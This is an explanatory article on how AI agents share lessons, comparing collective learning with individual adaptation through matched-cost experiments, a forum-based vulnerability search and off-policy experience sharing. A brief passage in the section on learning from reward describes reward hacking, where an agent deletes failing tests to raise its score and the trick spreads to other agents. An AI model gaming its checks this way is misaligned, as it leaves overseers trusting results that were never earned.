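# Collective learning and individual adaptation in multi-agent AI systems

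## What one agent can learn and pass to another

In a system of several AI agents, collective learning is improvement that uses what other agents learned, while individual adaptation is improvement that draws only on an agent's own experience. Biologists make much the same distinction for animals. In *Social behavior mediates the use of social and personal information in wild jays*, for example, learning from personal experience means trial and error, while social learning means changing behaviour after contact with "another animal or its products".

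The distinction began to matter for AI when developers gave language models tools and memory and set many of them to work side by side. These agents often run into problems that another agent has already solved, and the solution is usually text or code that is easy to copy. It is much less obvious whether copying leaves the group better off than if the same agents had learned alone with the same total resources.

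For example, five coding agents might be fixing different bugs in the same software repository, where one package, `billing`, needs the compiled output of another, `core`. On a fresh copy of the repository, the tests for `billing` stop with a missing-module error, which looks like a bug in `billing`. Four of the agents look for that bug. The fifth builds `core` first, and the tests run.

Real repositories contain many facts like this. The maintainers of systemd, a basic component of most Linux systems, keep an instruction file for coding agents, *AGENTS.md*, in which they tell agents to build the whole project and never compile single files. They ask contributors to add an instruction only after seeing an agent make the mistake it addresses. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories and found test procedures in about three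 quarters of them.

### Weights and harness

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training and which are used to predict the text that follows an input. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent is a model together with its harness, acting over several steps to complete a task. The harness is everything around the weights that shapes the agent's behaviour, namely instructions, memory, tools and control code. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) both give the equation agent = model + harness. *Harness Engineering* examines the source code of eleven such systems. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines of Python and a single tool, the command line.

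Those 100 lines run a simple loop. The harness sends the model its instructions and the task, and the model replies with a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or the run reaches a limit on steps or cost. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, containing what the agent observed and did at each step and the outcome.

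*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) lists four things an agent can change about itself: the model, the context it works from (instructions and memory), its tools, and the architecture that ties the steps together. The first is in the weights and the rest are in the harness. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so when the fifth agent's session ends, its discovery about `core` is lost unless the harness has saved it. Many harnesses save nothing. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five systems, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, that treated every task as independent of the last.

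### Learning from reward

A reward is a score for an attempt, such as the share of tests that pass. An agent can learn from it in two ways. In the first, the harness changes and the weights stay fixed. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), agents revise a file of written instructions. A program proposes a rewrite, scores it on 100 training examples and adds it to the agent's library. The agent can then pick any saved version for its next task. Microsoft's *EvoLib* similarly extracts skills and insights from past attempts, merges those that resemble each other and gives more priority to those that keep proving useful, without external feedback.

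The second route is reinforcement fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues consider learning in the prompt easier but more limited, and think deeper adaptation to an environment calls for changing the weights.

On either route, the agent has to decide how much effort to put into looking for something better. The textbook version is a row of slot machines, each paying a random amount around an average the player does not know. With every pull, the player earns money and learns something about that machine. Exploitation means pulling the best machine known so far, while exploration means trying machines of unknown value.

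A common rule for balancing the two adds a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*) to each machine's average payout, where *t* is the total number of pulls so far and *n* is the number on that machine, and then pulls the machine with the highest sum. For example, if payouts lie between 0 and 1, machine A has averaged 0.6 over 20 pulls, and machine B paid 0.5 on its only pull, the bonuses are 0.55 for A and 2.47 for B. The rule picks B despite its lower average because a single pull is weak evidence of its true average. If B keeps averaging 0.5, the rule returns to A once B has been pulled fifteen times in total.

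The coding agents face the same choice. Suppose the fifth agent got the tests running by building the whole repository, which takes ten minutes. A command that builds only `core` might take twenty seconds, but it may not exist, and searching for it uses tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for). An agent that has copied a working recipe from another agent has less reason to look for a faster one.

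Reward hacking is earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the task. For example, an agent scored on the share of tests that pass can delete the tests that fail. Such a trick can spread between agents in the same ways as the lesson about `core`.

### From trajectory to weights

The fifth agent can hand over its discovery in five forms, and they differ in how much interpretation they leave to the receiver.

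The rawest thing an agent can pass on is its trajectory, which might include forty commands, the error messages, the false starts, and the build that worked. This record is nearly complete, but the receiver has to spend tokens reading all of it and work out which commands mattered. That becomes impractical at scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Compression Spectrum*, give the example of an agent that stores 1,000 episodes of about 500 tokens each, and so has half a million tokens to index and search at every decision. They roughly estimate that notes on single events are 5 to 20 times shorter than the raw record, skills 50 to 500 times shorter, and general rules at least 1,000 times shorter.

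The next form is a written lesson, such as "build `core` before testing `billing`". The harness has to show it to the receiver at the right moment, and the receiver has to trust it and turn it into commands. The lesson omits the evidence behind it and usually the conditions under which it applies, so a reader can't tell whether it still holds after the packages have been reorganised.

A single sentence is enough to pass on some facts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on a repository with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved. Nothing in the code recorded that decision. Agents without a note about it guessed, and their repeated-mistake rate was 1.00. With the note, the rate was 0.00 for both a frontier model and a small one. This is the most favourable case for a note, because agents could not have found the answer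 by searching. Notes help much less when the code already contains the lesson. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without repository instruction files. The files consistently raised the cost and the number of steps, while their effect on success was too small to distinguish from chance. The lesson about `core` falls between these cases, because an agent can find it unaided but has to search for it.

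A skill is a written, reusable procedure that an agent reads when it does a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a format in which a skill is a folder with a main text file. The agent sees only the skill's name and description at the start, and loads the full text if the task seems to call for it. So the receiver has to recognise that the skill applies, and then follow it. Consider a skill for testing any package in the repository (look up what it depends on, build those packages, run the tests). Because it is general, it covers cases that the fifth agent never met, but it leaves out the particulars of the case that agent did meet.

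The quality of distilled skills depends heavily on the trajectories they come from. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model wrote skills from pools of trajectories with different shares of successes. The pools made up entirely of failures consistently gave the worst skills. The five agents show why, because the four that failed together have a thorough record of what does not work, but that record contains nothing about `core`. Quality also depends on who writes the skills. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which curated skills raised success by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that models generated for themselves gave no improvement.

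The fifth agent could also pass on a tool or a code change, such as a script that builds `core` and then runs the tests. The receiver can run the script without reading it. If the agent instead changes the repository so that the ordinary test command triggers the build, its colleagues don't have to do anything once the maintainers merge the change. But they also don't learn why the build is there. When the packages change and the script breaks, an agent that knows only the script has to hunt for the bug again.

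The last form a lesson can take is updated model weights. A receiver running the same model can load them directly, while a different model has to be trained on the trajectories. The receiver then needs no notes or retrieval, and the lesson takes up no room in its prompt. But developers can no longer inspect the lesson, or correct or remove it without more training. The lesson is also tied to one model. *Stratum* (2026) makes the same point about repository knowledge kept as a model's cached internal state, which developers have to rebuild whenever they change the model. Van Duijn and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be too slow in most applications to take in new information as it arrives.

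### What counts as collective learning

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair, *a* = (*m*, *h*), model and harness, and count it as changed when either part changes. Their notation makes the two definitions easy to state. Let *τᵢ* be agent *i*'s own trajectories, with their rewards. In individual adaptation the agent updates itself from those alone:

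*aᵢ* → *f*(*aᵢ*, *τᵢ*)

In collective learning something from another agent enters the update:

*aᵢ* → *f*(*aᵢ*, *τᵢ*, *kⱼ*), with *j* ≠ *i*

Here *kⱼ* is agent *j*'s trajectory or anything distilled from it. In both cases, the change must outlast the current task, which is also one of Gao and colleagues' criteria for a self-evolving agent, and must make the agent better at later tasks than it would otherwise have been.

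The equations don't cover a merged fix to the test command, which changes the repository but none of the agents. It still counts as collective learning, because the other four agents now use what the fifth learned, through what the biologists call its "products". Collective learning also doesn't have to be mutual. Four agents that copy from a fifth and give nothing back are learning collectively, though Zong and colleagues reserve the word "co-evolution" for agents that keep reshaping one another.

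Agents often pass on what they learn through a shared store that they all add to and retrieve from. The store can be as simple as a single file.

Many multi-agent systems do none of this. The most common kind divides one task among several agents. In Anthropic's Research feature, for example, a lead agent plans a piece of research and creates other agents to search in parallel. If the five coding agents split five bugs in the same way, they finish sooner, but each of them can still have trouble with the missing build the next day.

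Debate is closer to collective learning because the agents exchange information, but they do so to reach one answer and normally keep nothing afterwards. Debate is also not easy to do well. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers divided the facts needed for a decision among the agents in groups of four, then let them discuss and vote. Groups running the best model found the right option about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17 to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts came close to 100%. It would have been collective learning if one of the four had written down what it heard and used it later.

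Copies of one model can act so much alike that they seem to have learned from one another, even if they never exchange anything. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their code branch the same name. So if all five coding agents build `core` first, that alone is no evidence that the lesson passed between them. Establishing that requires tracing the lesson through a file, a message or a training run, or cutting the channel and seeing whether the behaviour goes away.

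### An agent that reads its own notes

A week later, the fifth agent starts a new session. The old session is gone and the model has kept nothing from it, but it opens a notes file and reads that `core` needs to be built first. This is mechanically the same as reading a colleague's note, since in both cases a model reads a sentence in a file. One could even argue that last week's session was a different agent, because only text survives from it.

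An agent that learns from its own notes is still adapting individually, because the notes are part of its harness, the harness is part of the agent, and the notes record the agent's own experience. Wilson (2026) draws the same boundary in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, a draft standard for Mozilla.ai, where an agent's local store is its "personal notebook" and sharing starts one level up, when an organisation's agents use a common store. Changing the agent's model during the week does not alter this classification, though the case is slightly weaker because the new model is reading what a different model worked out. Once a second agent writes in the file, the notebook becomes a shared store and the learning no longer counts as individual adaptation. Lines that a human developer wrote unprompted are neither individual nor collective learning, and *Inside the Scaffold* treats them as configuration.

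The classification matters when measuring the benefit of sharing. Suppose discovering the build step takes 40,000 tokens. Five isolated agents with notebooks use 200,000 tokens in total in the first week and almost none after that. Five agents with a shared store use 40,000 once, plus the tokens needed to read the store, provided the other four check it before working out the step themselves. But if the experimenter takes the notebooks away from the isolated agents, they use 200,000 tokens again every week, and the experimenter will attribute to sharing some savings that private notebooks would also have produced.

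## What it means to learn better together than apart

Experimenters can make sharing look better than it is by taking the notebooks away from the isolated agents. They often also give the sharing group more agents, more tokens, more attempts at each task or a freer choice of what to work on. Any of these can raise the group's score even if no agent learns anything from another.

A group can outperform a single agent just by making more attempts, which is easy to overlook. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had coding agents search 20 repositories for bugs and checked their reports against the bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. A single search with Meta's model Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of those bugs on average. Five searches, run with no contact between them, found 26.7% when pooled.

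The same thing happens with debate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-analysed published comparisons between communicating agents and single ones. In results from Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five separate answers 74.7%. The vote also takes less computation than the debate, because it uses only the answers the five agents gave before debating. In the five studies that compared communicating agents with both a single attempt and repeated sampling, the communicating agents beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared against repeated sampling. Most of the studies are sceptical audits, so the proportion of wins that disappear may be lower in the field as a whole.

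*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with several kinds of agent team on questions that required combining several facts. Each system got the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The single agent came first, or tied for first within the margin of error, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela also argue on theoretical grounds that an agent's messages can't contain more information about the answer than the original text, because the agent writes them from what it has read, so a single agent that reads everything and makes full use of it loses nothing by working alone.

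That argument is weaker for learning. Five agents that have spent a week on different bugs have different trajectories, so one can send another information it has never seen. Sharing could therefore help, but finding out whether it does requires an experiment with the right comparison.

### Performance at equal cost

Jha and colleagues define that comparison for populations, meaning sets of agents whose joint performance and joint cost the experimenter measures. In their social population, an agent can see the skill a peer used in the previous round and the reward it earned. The solo population is identical except that its agents lack this ability.

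Each population has *N* agents, and each agent works on its own tasks. In round *t*, agent *i* picks a skill to use. Let *μᵢₜ* be the reward that this skill earns on average on that agent's tasks. The population's performance in the round is the mean over its agents:

*Jₜ* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *μᵢₜ*

The cumulative cost *Cₜ* is the total number of tokens that all *N* agents have spent up to round *t*, including those spent on deciding whether to learn something, learning it, choosing a skill and using it.

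Two populations rarely spend at the same speed, so comparing them round by round would be unfair. Jha and colleagues instead fix a budget *C* and take each population's expected performance in the last round it can finish within that budget. The difference is the social advantage:

Δ*J*(*C*) = *J*(social; *C*) − *J*(solo; *C*)

Since the solo population also has *N* agents working in parallel, a positive Δ*J*(*C*) can't come from having more workers.

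The five coding agents from the previous section illustrate the formula. Suppose one agent uses the 40,000 tokens needed to find the build step while the other four wait, and each of the four then uses 2,000 tokens to read its note. After 48,000 tokens in total, all five can run the tests. Five isolated agents working at the same pace would have used 9,600 tokens each by then, and none would have found the step. If *J* is the share of agents that can run the tests, Δ*J*(48,000) is 100 percentage points. By 200,000 tokens, the isolated agents have all found the step too, so Δ*J*(200,000) is zero. Sharing let the population learn the step sooner, so any claim of a social advantage must include the token budget at which it was measured.

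If all five agents start searching at once, none gets a head start, because each has finished its own search by the time there is a note to read.

In real experiments the two populations usually end up with different totals. Jha and colleagues read both learning curves at the smaller total, interpolating between saved checkpoints, and subtract. This is reasonable but imperfect, because neither population planned for that budget, and agents that knew they had a smaller one might have used it differently.

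### Counting the search behind a copied skill

An agent that copies a solution uses far fewer resources than one that searches for it. But another agent had to find the solution first, so the population's total resource use has to include that search.

The comparison should also include the tokens used on failed searches. Suppose three agents each tried a different approach to the missing build, and only one worked. Nobody knew beforehand which one it would be, so the tokens used on the two failed approaches belong in the total for the discovery. If the experimenter counts only the successful search for the sharing population but every search for the solo population, sharing will seem better even when it contributes nothing.

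Copying also leads agents to write fewer tokens but read more, so counting only written tokens misses part of the total. With one of their models, Jha and colleagues found that the social population wrote about 4.3 million fewer tokens than the solo one but read about 2.5 million more. The net reduction was 1.7 million tokens, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

The social and solo populations also need access to the same resources, apart from other agents. In one early design, Jha and colleagues let social agents acquire better skills from peers but gave solo agents no way to get those skills. When they removed this restriction, most of the social advantage vanished.

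### More efficient, not more effective

Besides the social advantage, Jha and colleagues report a simpler measure, reward per token. It adds up a population's performance over all *T* rounds and divides by the average number of tokens each agent spent:

*E* = (*J₁* + *J₂* + … + *J*<sub>*T*</sub>) / (*C*<sub>*T*</sub> / *N*)

This measure can favour sharing even when there is no social advantage. The following invented example is modelled on one by Jha and colleagues about two students preparing for an exam. Two populations of five agents work for four rounds, and their scores are identical whenever they have used the same number of tokens. After 10 million tokens, the sharing population stops searching for better skills and keeps using the ones it has, which, for simplicity, uses no tokens. The isolated population keeps searching until it has used 20 million.

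| Round | Isolated: tokens so far | Isolated: score | Sharing: tokens so far | Sharing: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 60% | 5 million | 60% |
| 2 | 10 million | 75% | 10 million | 75% |
| 3 | 15 million | 77% | 10 million | 75% |
| 4 | 20 million | 78% | 10 million | 75% |

The isolated agents' scores add up to 2.90, and each agent used 4 million tokens, so *E* is 0.73 per million tokens. The sharing agents' scores add up to 2.85, and each used 2 million tokens, so *E* is 1.43, nearly twice as high. But Δ*J* is zero at both 5 million and 10 million tokens, and no comparison is available beyond that. In Jha and colleagues' terms, the sharing population is more efficient but not more effective.

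All of the difference comes from when each population stopped. An experimenter could have saved as many tokens by telling the isolated agents to stop at 10 million. The saving is still useful, since a developer who pays for the tokens would probably prefer the population that gave up the last three points, and perhaps the agents stopped because they could see that their peers had nothing better. But spending less is easy to mistake for learning more. One of the models that Jha and colleagues tested showed roughly this pattern, using about a third fewer learning tokens with no clear advantage at equal cost.

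The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. A population that is ahead at every budget can finish with a lower *E* than a worse one that stopped early, if the better population keeps using a lot of resources for tiny improvements.

### A search for software vulnerabilities

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that looks at first like strong evidence for sharing. Its researchers gave 45 agents running its model Claude Mythos Preview the same prompt and a virtual machine each, and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate on a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each submission was valid and new. For comparison, the researchers also used their standard method, assigning each agent a part of the code to work on alone. The agents with the forum found 266 vulnerabilities using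 27 million tokens, while the isolated agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

The forum group made almost thirteen times as many finds, but it also used about four times as many tokens. Its finds came at a roughly constant rate, so it would have had about 64 after 6.5 million tokens. This crude estimate for equal token use reduces its advantage from thirteenfold to threefold.

Much of the remaining gap comes from where the agents looked. The researchers pointed the isolated agents at each project's core directories, while the forum group could search anywhere and found roughly half of its 266 vulnerabilities outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability when only the core directories count. The forum group still found about 32 vulnerabilities there per 6.5 million tokens, against 21 for the isolated agents. But each method was run only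 once, and by chance alone the count of 21 could have been anywhere between about 13 and 32.

Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. But the small overlap alone doesn't show that agents with a forum search differently from agents without one, because repeating an identical search also produces different findings. When Paina and colleagues repeated a search with the same agent, on average only 57% of one run's findings reappeared in another run for one model, and 63% for a second. The forum group found 12 of the isolated agents' 21, which is also 57%. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, scanned the image library Pillow ten times with the same model, rules and list of suspicious places in the code. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 locations. Together they reported 243, of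 which only 56 appeared in all ten. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), two runs of the same model shared between 35% and 83% of their combined findings.

Those repeated searches were of similar size, though, whereas the forum group found around 133 vulnerabilities in the core directories alone. Even so, it found only 57% of the isolated agents' 21, which suggests that many more remain to be found. If the 21 are a fair sample of what agents can find in the core directories, the forum group's 133 are also about 57% of the total, which would be about 230. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to pick up the easy cases first. Wu and colleagues used a more refined version of this reasoning for Pillow and estimated that their system could report about 302 locations, some 60 more than ten scans had found.

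With so many vulnerabilities left, a second batch of isolated agents would probably have found plenty of new ones too. The overlap therefore reflects the size of the pool and is very weak evidence about the forum. To measure the forum's contribution, the researchers would have needed a third group of 45 agents with the same prompt, freedom to roam and token budget, but no forum. They noticed that agents in the forum group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, and they expect specialisation and coordination to beat uncoordinated search in future. They may well be right, but roaming agents could also specialise without a forum, and the experiment had no group to test this.

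Even the third group wouldn't show whether the content of the messages mattered. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a task in which five agents shared facts that favoured a wrong answer and held the decisive facts separately. Debate got 18.2% of the questions right, while a vote over 30 answers from agents that didn't communicate got 1.0% using almost the same number of tokens. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with messages about other questions, accuracy rose to 24.8%, about the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The genuine messages mostly reinforced the wrong answer. An agent whose four peers all gave that answer changed its mind 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. The run with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens, so the comparison isn't clean, but debate's gain over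 voting seems unlikely to have come from agents learning facts from one another.

### When time or coverage matters more than tokens

A fair objection to all this is that tokens are often not what people care about. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the run took 10,000 agents and 88 hours. A single agent would need about a century to work that many hours. Someone who wants the proof this week will pay for wasted tokens. Likewise, a company that fears attackers may want to find every vulnerability in every directory, whatever each one costs.

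However, speed alone isn't evidence for sharing, because 10,000 agents that never communicate also get through a century of work in 88 hours. Any benefit of sharing has to be measured against those isolated agents, and the matched-cost criterion already allows for this by giving the solo population the same number of agents.

If elapsed time is the scarce resource, the experimenter can match time instead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes logging six resources (thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, number of separate samples, and calls to outside tools) and declaring, before anyone sees the results, which of them the comparison will match. A gain then counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of the matched resources. A baseline that used no more and did at least as well rules a gain out. Under this rule, the result of 266 finds against 21 is inconclusive at matched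 tokens, because the isolated agents had fewer tokens available.

Comparing agents over equal time can change whether learning together looks better. The four coding agents that wait for a note about `core` save the population 152,000 tokens, but they finish slightly later than if they had searched for themselves, because they still have to read the note. A developer in a hurry should therefore let all five search.

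To measure coverage, the experimenter can instead define *J* as the number of distinct vulnerabilities that the whole population finds in all the code, so that two agents reporting the same flaw count once. If a forum keeps agents from duplicating one another's work, the benefit will appear in Δ*J*. But the isolated agents must be free to search the same code, since they cannot find vulnerabilities in places they never look, however many tokens they use. The Pillow scans illustrate this. Wu and colleagues knew of 21 vulnerabilities that the project had later disclosed and fixed, but their rules and filters passed only five of them to the model, so repeat scans could not have found the other sixteen. Over ten scans, the model reported four of the five at least once.

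The choice of unit also matters when the populations run different models. On the Pillow candidates, a scan with the small model GPT-5 mini used 723 million tokens and cost about $161. A scan with GPT-5.5 used 309 million tokens, cost about $900 and reported slightly fewer findings. Matching tokens would favour GPT-5.5, while matching dollars would favour GPT-5 mini by a wide margin. Tokens are a sensible unit when both populations run the same model, as in Jha and colleagues' experiments. For mixed populations, experimenters should also report the cost in money.

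## Training on another agent's trajectories

An agent that learns by changing its weights can train on its own trajectories or on another agent's. Using another agent's seems attractive because trajectories take a lot of work to produce but almost none to send. Researchers have tried this since the early 1990s, at first with small programs that learned simple games, and ran into a difficulty that people who train language models still face.

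### Hunters on a grid

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents that cooperate while learning outperform the same number of agents that learn alone, and what drawbacks cooperation has. His agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid, and each could see only the cells around it. He let them share sensations, episodes or learned policies.

Hunters that shared sensations sent each other what they could see. This helped if they could see far enough. When they could see only a very short distance, sharing slowed their training, because a hunter couldn't keep the prey in view long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

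Whenever a hunter caught its prey, it sent the whole episode, or trajectory, to its partner, which replayed it and learned from it as if the experience were its own. Hunters that shared policies either both updated a single policy or averaged their two policies at regular intervals.

Sharing episodes or policies made the hunters learn faster, but the independent hunters eventually did just as well, so the social advantage shrank to zero, as it does for the coding agents and their build step. The fastest learners were novices that received episodes from an expert hunter, but Tan programmed that expert to take the shortest path, so the novices did not have to spend any training on developing its skill.

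Other kinds of cooperation did raise final performance. Hunters that shared sensations and could see far enough still caught prey faster than independent ones after training had ended. When two hunters had to catch the prey together, those that could sense their partner's position started more slowly because they had many more situations to learn about, but they later overtook the independent hunters and stayed ahead. In both cases the hunters benefited from information they used during the hunt rather than from lessons passed between them.

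Tan's hunters could use each other's episodes unaltered because they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. If a hunter sees prey to its left, moves left and catches it, that is equally good evidence about moving left no matter which hunter did it.

### Evidence from a different policy

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Reinforcement fine-tuning usually adjusts the policy directly, using a calculation that assumes the training attempts came from that same policy. Another agent's attempts came from a different policy, so they are biased evidence about what the learner does, with too many of the actions the other agent favours and too few of the learner's own.

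Importance weighting corrects for the difference between the learner's policy and the source's. The learner weights each borrowed step by the probability that it would have taken the action, divided by the probability that the source would have.

Suppose two coding agents encounter the missing-module error. The learner would build the whole repository with probability 0.1 and the source with probability 0.8; otherwise, each would search `billing` for a bug. Each of the source's builds gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and each of its searches gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. In 100 steps, the source builds about 80 times and searches about 20 times. After weighting, the 80 builds count as 10 and the 20 searches as 90, which matches the learner's own mix.

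If the roles are reversed, so that the learner would build with probability 0.8 and the source with probability 0.1, each borrowed build has a weight of 8. The correction is still right on average, but it rests on very few examples. In ten steps, there is a 35% chance that the source never builds, which leaves the learner with no evidence about its own most common action. If the source builds three times, those builds count as 24.

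Importance weighting becomes less stable over a whole trajectory because the weights of successive steps multiply. Three steps with a weight of 8 each give a product of 512. If the learner gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher than the source does, the product is about 21,000. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the weights can vary enormously over long trajectories, and that the usual remedies reduce this instability but don't remove it.

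One remedy is to cap the weights, often at 1, but this brings back some of the bias. In the first example, the 20 searches would count as 20 instead of 90, so the learner would evaluate a policy that builds a third of the time instead of a tenth. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) gives an extreme case, in which one agent almost always turns left and the other almost always turns right. With capped weights, the learner estimates the average value of left and right, no matter how much data it has.

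### Sharing experience in games

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built importance weights into the training of several agents at once. Each agent has a policy π (the actor) and an estimate *V* of the reward still to come (the critic). Training adjusts agent *i*'s policy to make this loss smaller:

*Lᵢ* = −δᵢ log πᵢ(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*) − λ Σ<sub>*k*≠*i*</sub> *wₖ* δₖ log πᵢ(*aₖ* | *oₖ*)

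The part before the sum is ordinary learning from the agent's own experience. Here πᵢ(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*) is the probability the agent gives to the action *aᵢ* that it took after observing *oᵢ*. The factor δᵢ measures how much better the step went than expected:

δᵢ = *rᵢ* + γ*Vᵢ*(*oᵢ*′) − *Vᵢ*(*oᵢ*)

δᵢ is the reward plus the estimated value of the next observation, discounted by γ (set to 0.99), minus the estimated value of the current observation. Reducing the loss makes the action more likely when δᵢ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

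The sum does the same for every other agent's step, using the learner's own critic to estimate how well the step went. The importance weight is *wₖ* = πᵢ(*aₖ* | *oₖ*) / πₖ(*aₖ* | *oₖ*), and λ sets how much other agents' experience counts. With λ = 0, each agent learns independently. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1.

They compared this method with independent agents and with agents that all shared one policy, on games with rare rewards. Each figure is an average over five runs.

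| Task | Independent | One common policy | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prey together (reward) | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging on a 15 × 15 grid (share of food collected) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Smaller warehouse (deliveries) | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Larger warehouse (deliveries) | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

Sharing made no significant difference on the easiest foraging task, and in a StarCraft battle none of the three kinds of agent learned to win. Every population took the same number of steps in the game, so the comparison is fair in the resource that mattered. The sharing agents trained on several times as much data, but this added only 0.4% to 4% to the running time.

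In these experiments, the importance weights mostly stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. The agents had learned from the same pool from the start, and their policies never drifted far apart. The method worked well, but it needed only small corrections. Weights like 0.125 and 8 would have been a much harder test.

Schmitt and colleagues had already run something closer to that test. They trained nine agents with different learning settings on a shared memory of 10 million observations, which supplied seven of every eight training examples. With capped weights alone, the agents did worse than agents with no memory. They then added a rule that ignores a step if the learner's policy is too far from the policy that the capped data effectively describe. In the coding example, the learner builds a tenth of the time, while the capped data describe a policy that builds a third of the time.

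With that rule, sharing helped. On 57 Atari games, after 50 million steps, the median score was 370% of human level when agents shared a memory and 233% when each had its own. On a set of three-dimensional tasks the gain was small, from 95.4% to 97.2%.

In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024) had each agent share only its most surprising steps. These were roughly the tenth whose outcomes differed most from the agent's predictions, judged against its last 1,500 steps. The agents used a form of Q-learning, so they needed no importance weights. Across seven games, this generally beat sharing nothing, and it also beat sharing everything. Christianos and colleagues had also tried sharing with Q-learning, but without a filter. Scores were clearly higher in foraging but did not change significantly in the warehouse.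 Gerstgrasser and colleagues suspect that the missing filter explains these mixed results.

### Pooling the answers of language models

Language models usually train by answering the same question several times. A program scores the answers, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues at Gensyn (2025) tested pooling with eight copies of Qwen2.5, a model with 0.5 billion parameters in the version they used. The models solved generated puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects for 2,000 rounds. In each round, every model trained on answers to eight questions, some its own and some from its peers. Total reward was 562 when none of the eight questions came from peers, 854 when two did, 1,093 when four did and 946 when six did.

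The best of these results is 94% above training alone, and the models that achieved it generated only half as many answers as the isolated ones. But before borrowing from their peers, they also discarded the groups of answers they could learn nothing from, while the isolated models had to train on everything they generated. An isolated model that could select its own most informative groups would have been a better baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the 94% came from sharing.

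The models probably learned partly how to format an answer from one another. Amico and colleagues dropped a separate reward for correct formatting because the right format spread through the group almost immediately. With six borrowed questions, the models' scores also swung up and down. Amico and colleagues suggest that weak models were making strong ones worse, and that the pool got worse when every model took more from it than it contributed. In a public trial with thousands of volunteers' computers, the same small model did better in the group than alone, but a stronger one, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, did not.

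The Gensyn models were trained without importance weights, and each borrowed answer was treated as if the model had written it itself. This may have worked because all eight started as the same model, so the weights would have started at 1.

Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, trained a mathematics specialist and a general model together on competition mathematics. The specialist got 69% of test problems right when it trained on pooled answers with importance weights, and 58% without the weights. The general model, also without weights, peaked near 54% and then fell to 46%. The weights don't fully solve the old difficulty, because even with them the two models' average accuracy was lower after pooled training than after training alone.

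Sharing answers more sparingly worked better. A model received a peer's answer only if all five of its own attempts at a problem had failed and the peer's answer was verifiably correct. Training then made that answer more likely, as if it were a demonstration. Training each model alone had raised the specialist's accuracy by 16.9 percentage points and the general model's by 21.5, and adding the peer's answers increased these gains to 17.9 and 25.3. Liu and colleagues ran each setup once, so the specialist's extra point could easily be chance. When they trained the models separately and only afterwards fine-tuned each on the other's successes, the models scored 8.1 and 6.9 points lower than with training alone.

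A similar mismatch arises even without a second agent. Developers often generate answers with one copy of a model while they train another, and the copies drift apart. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports that the average importance weight moved away from 1 when this happened. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes training an agent model called ROME with capped weights for failed trajectories and imitation of successful ones.

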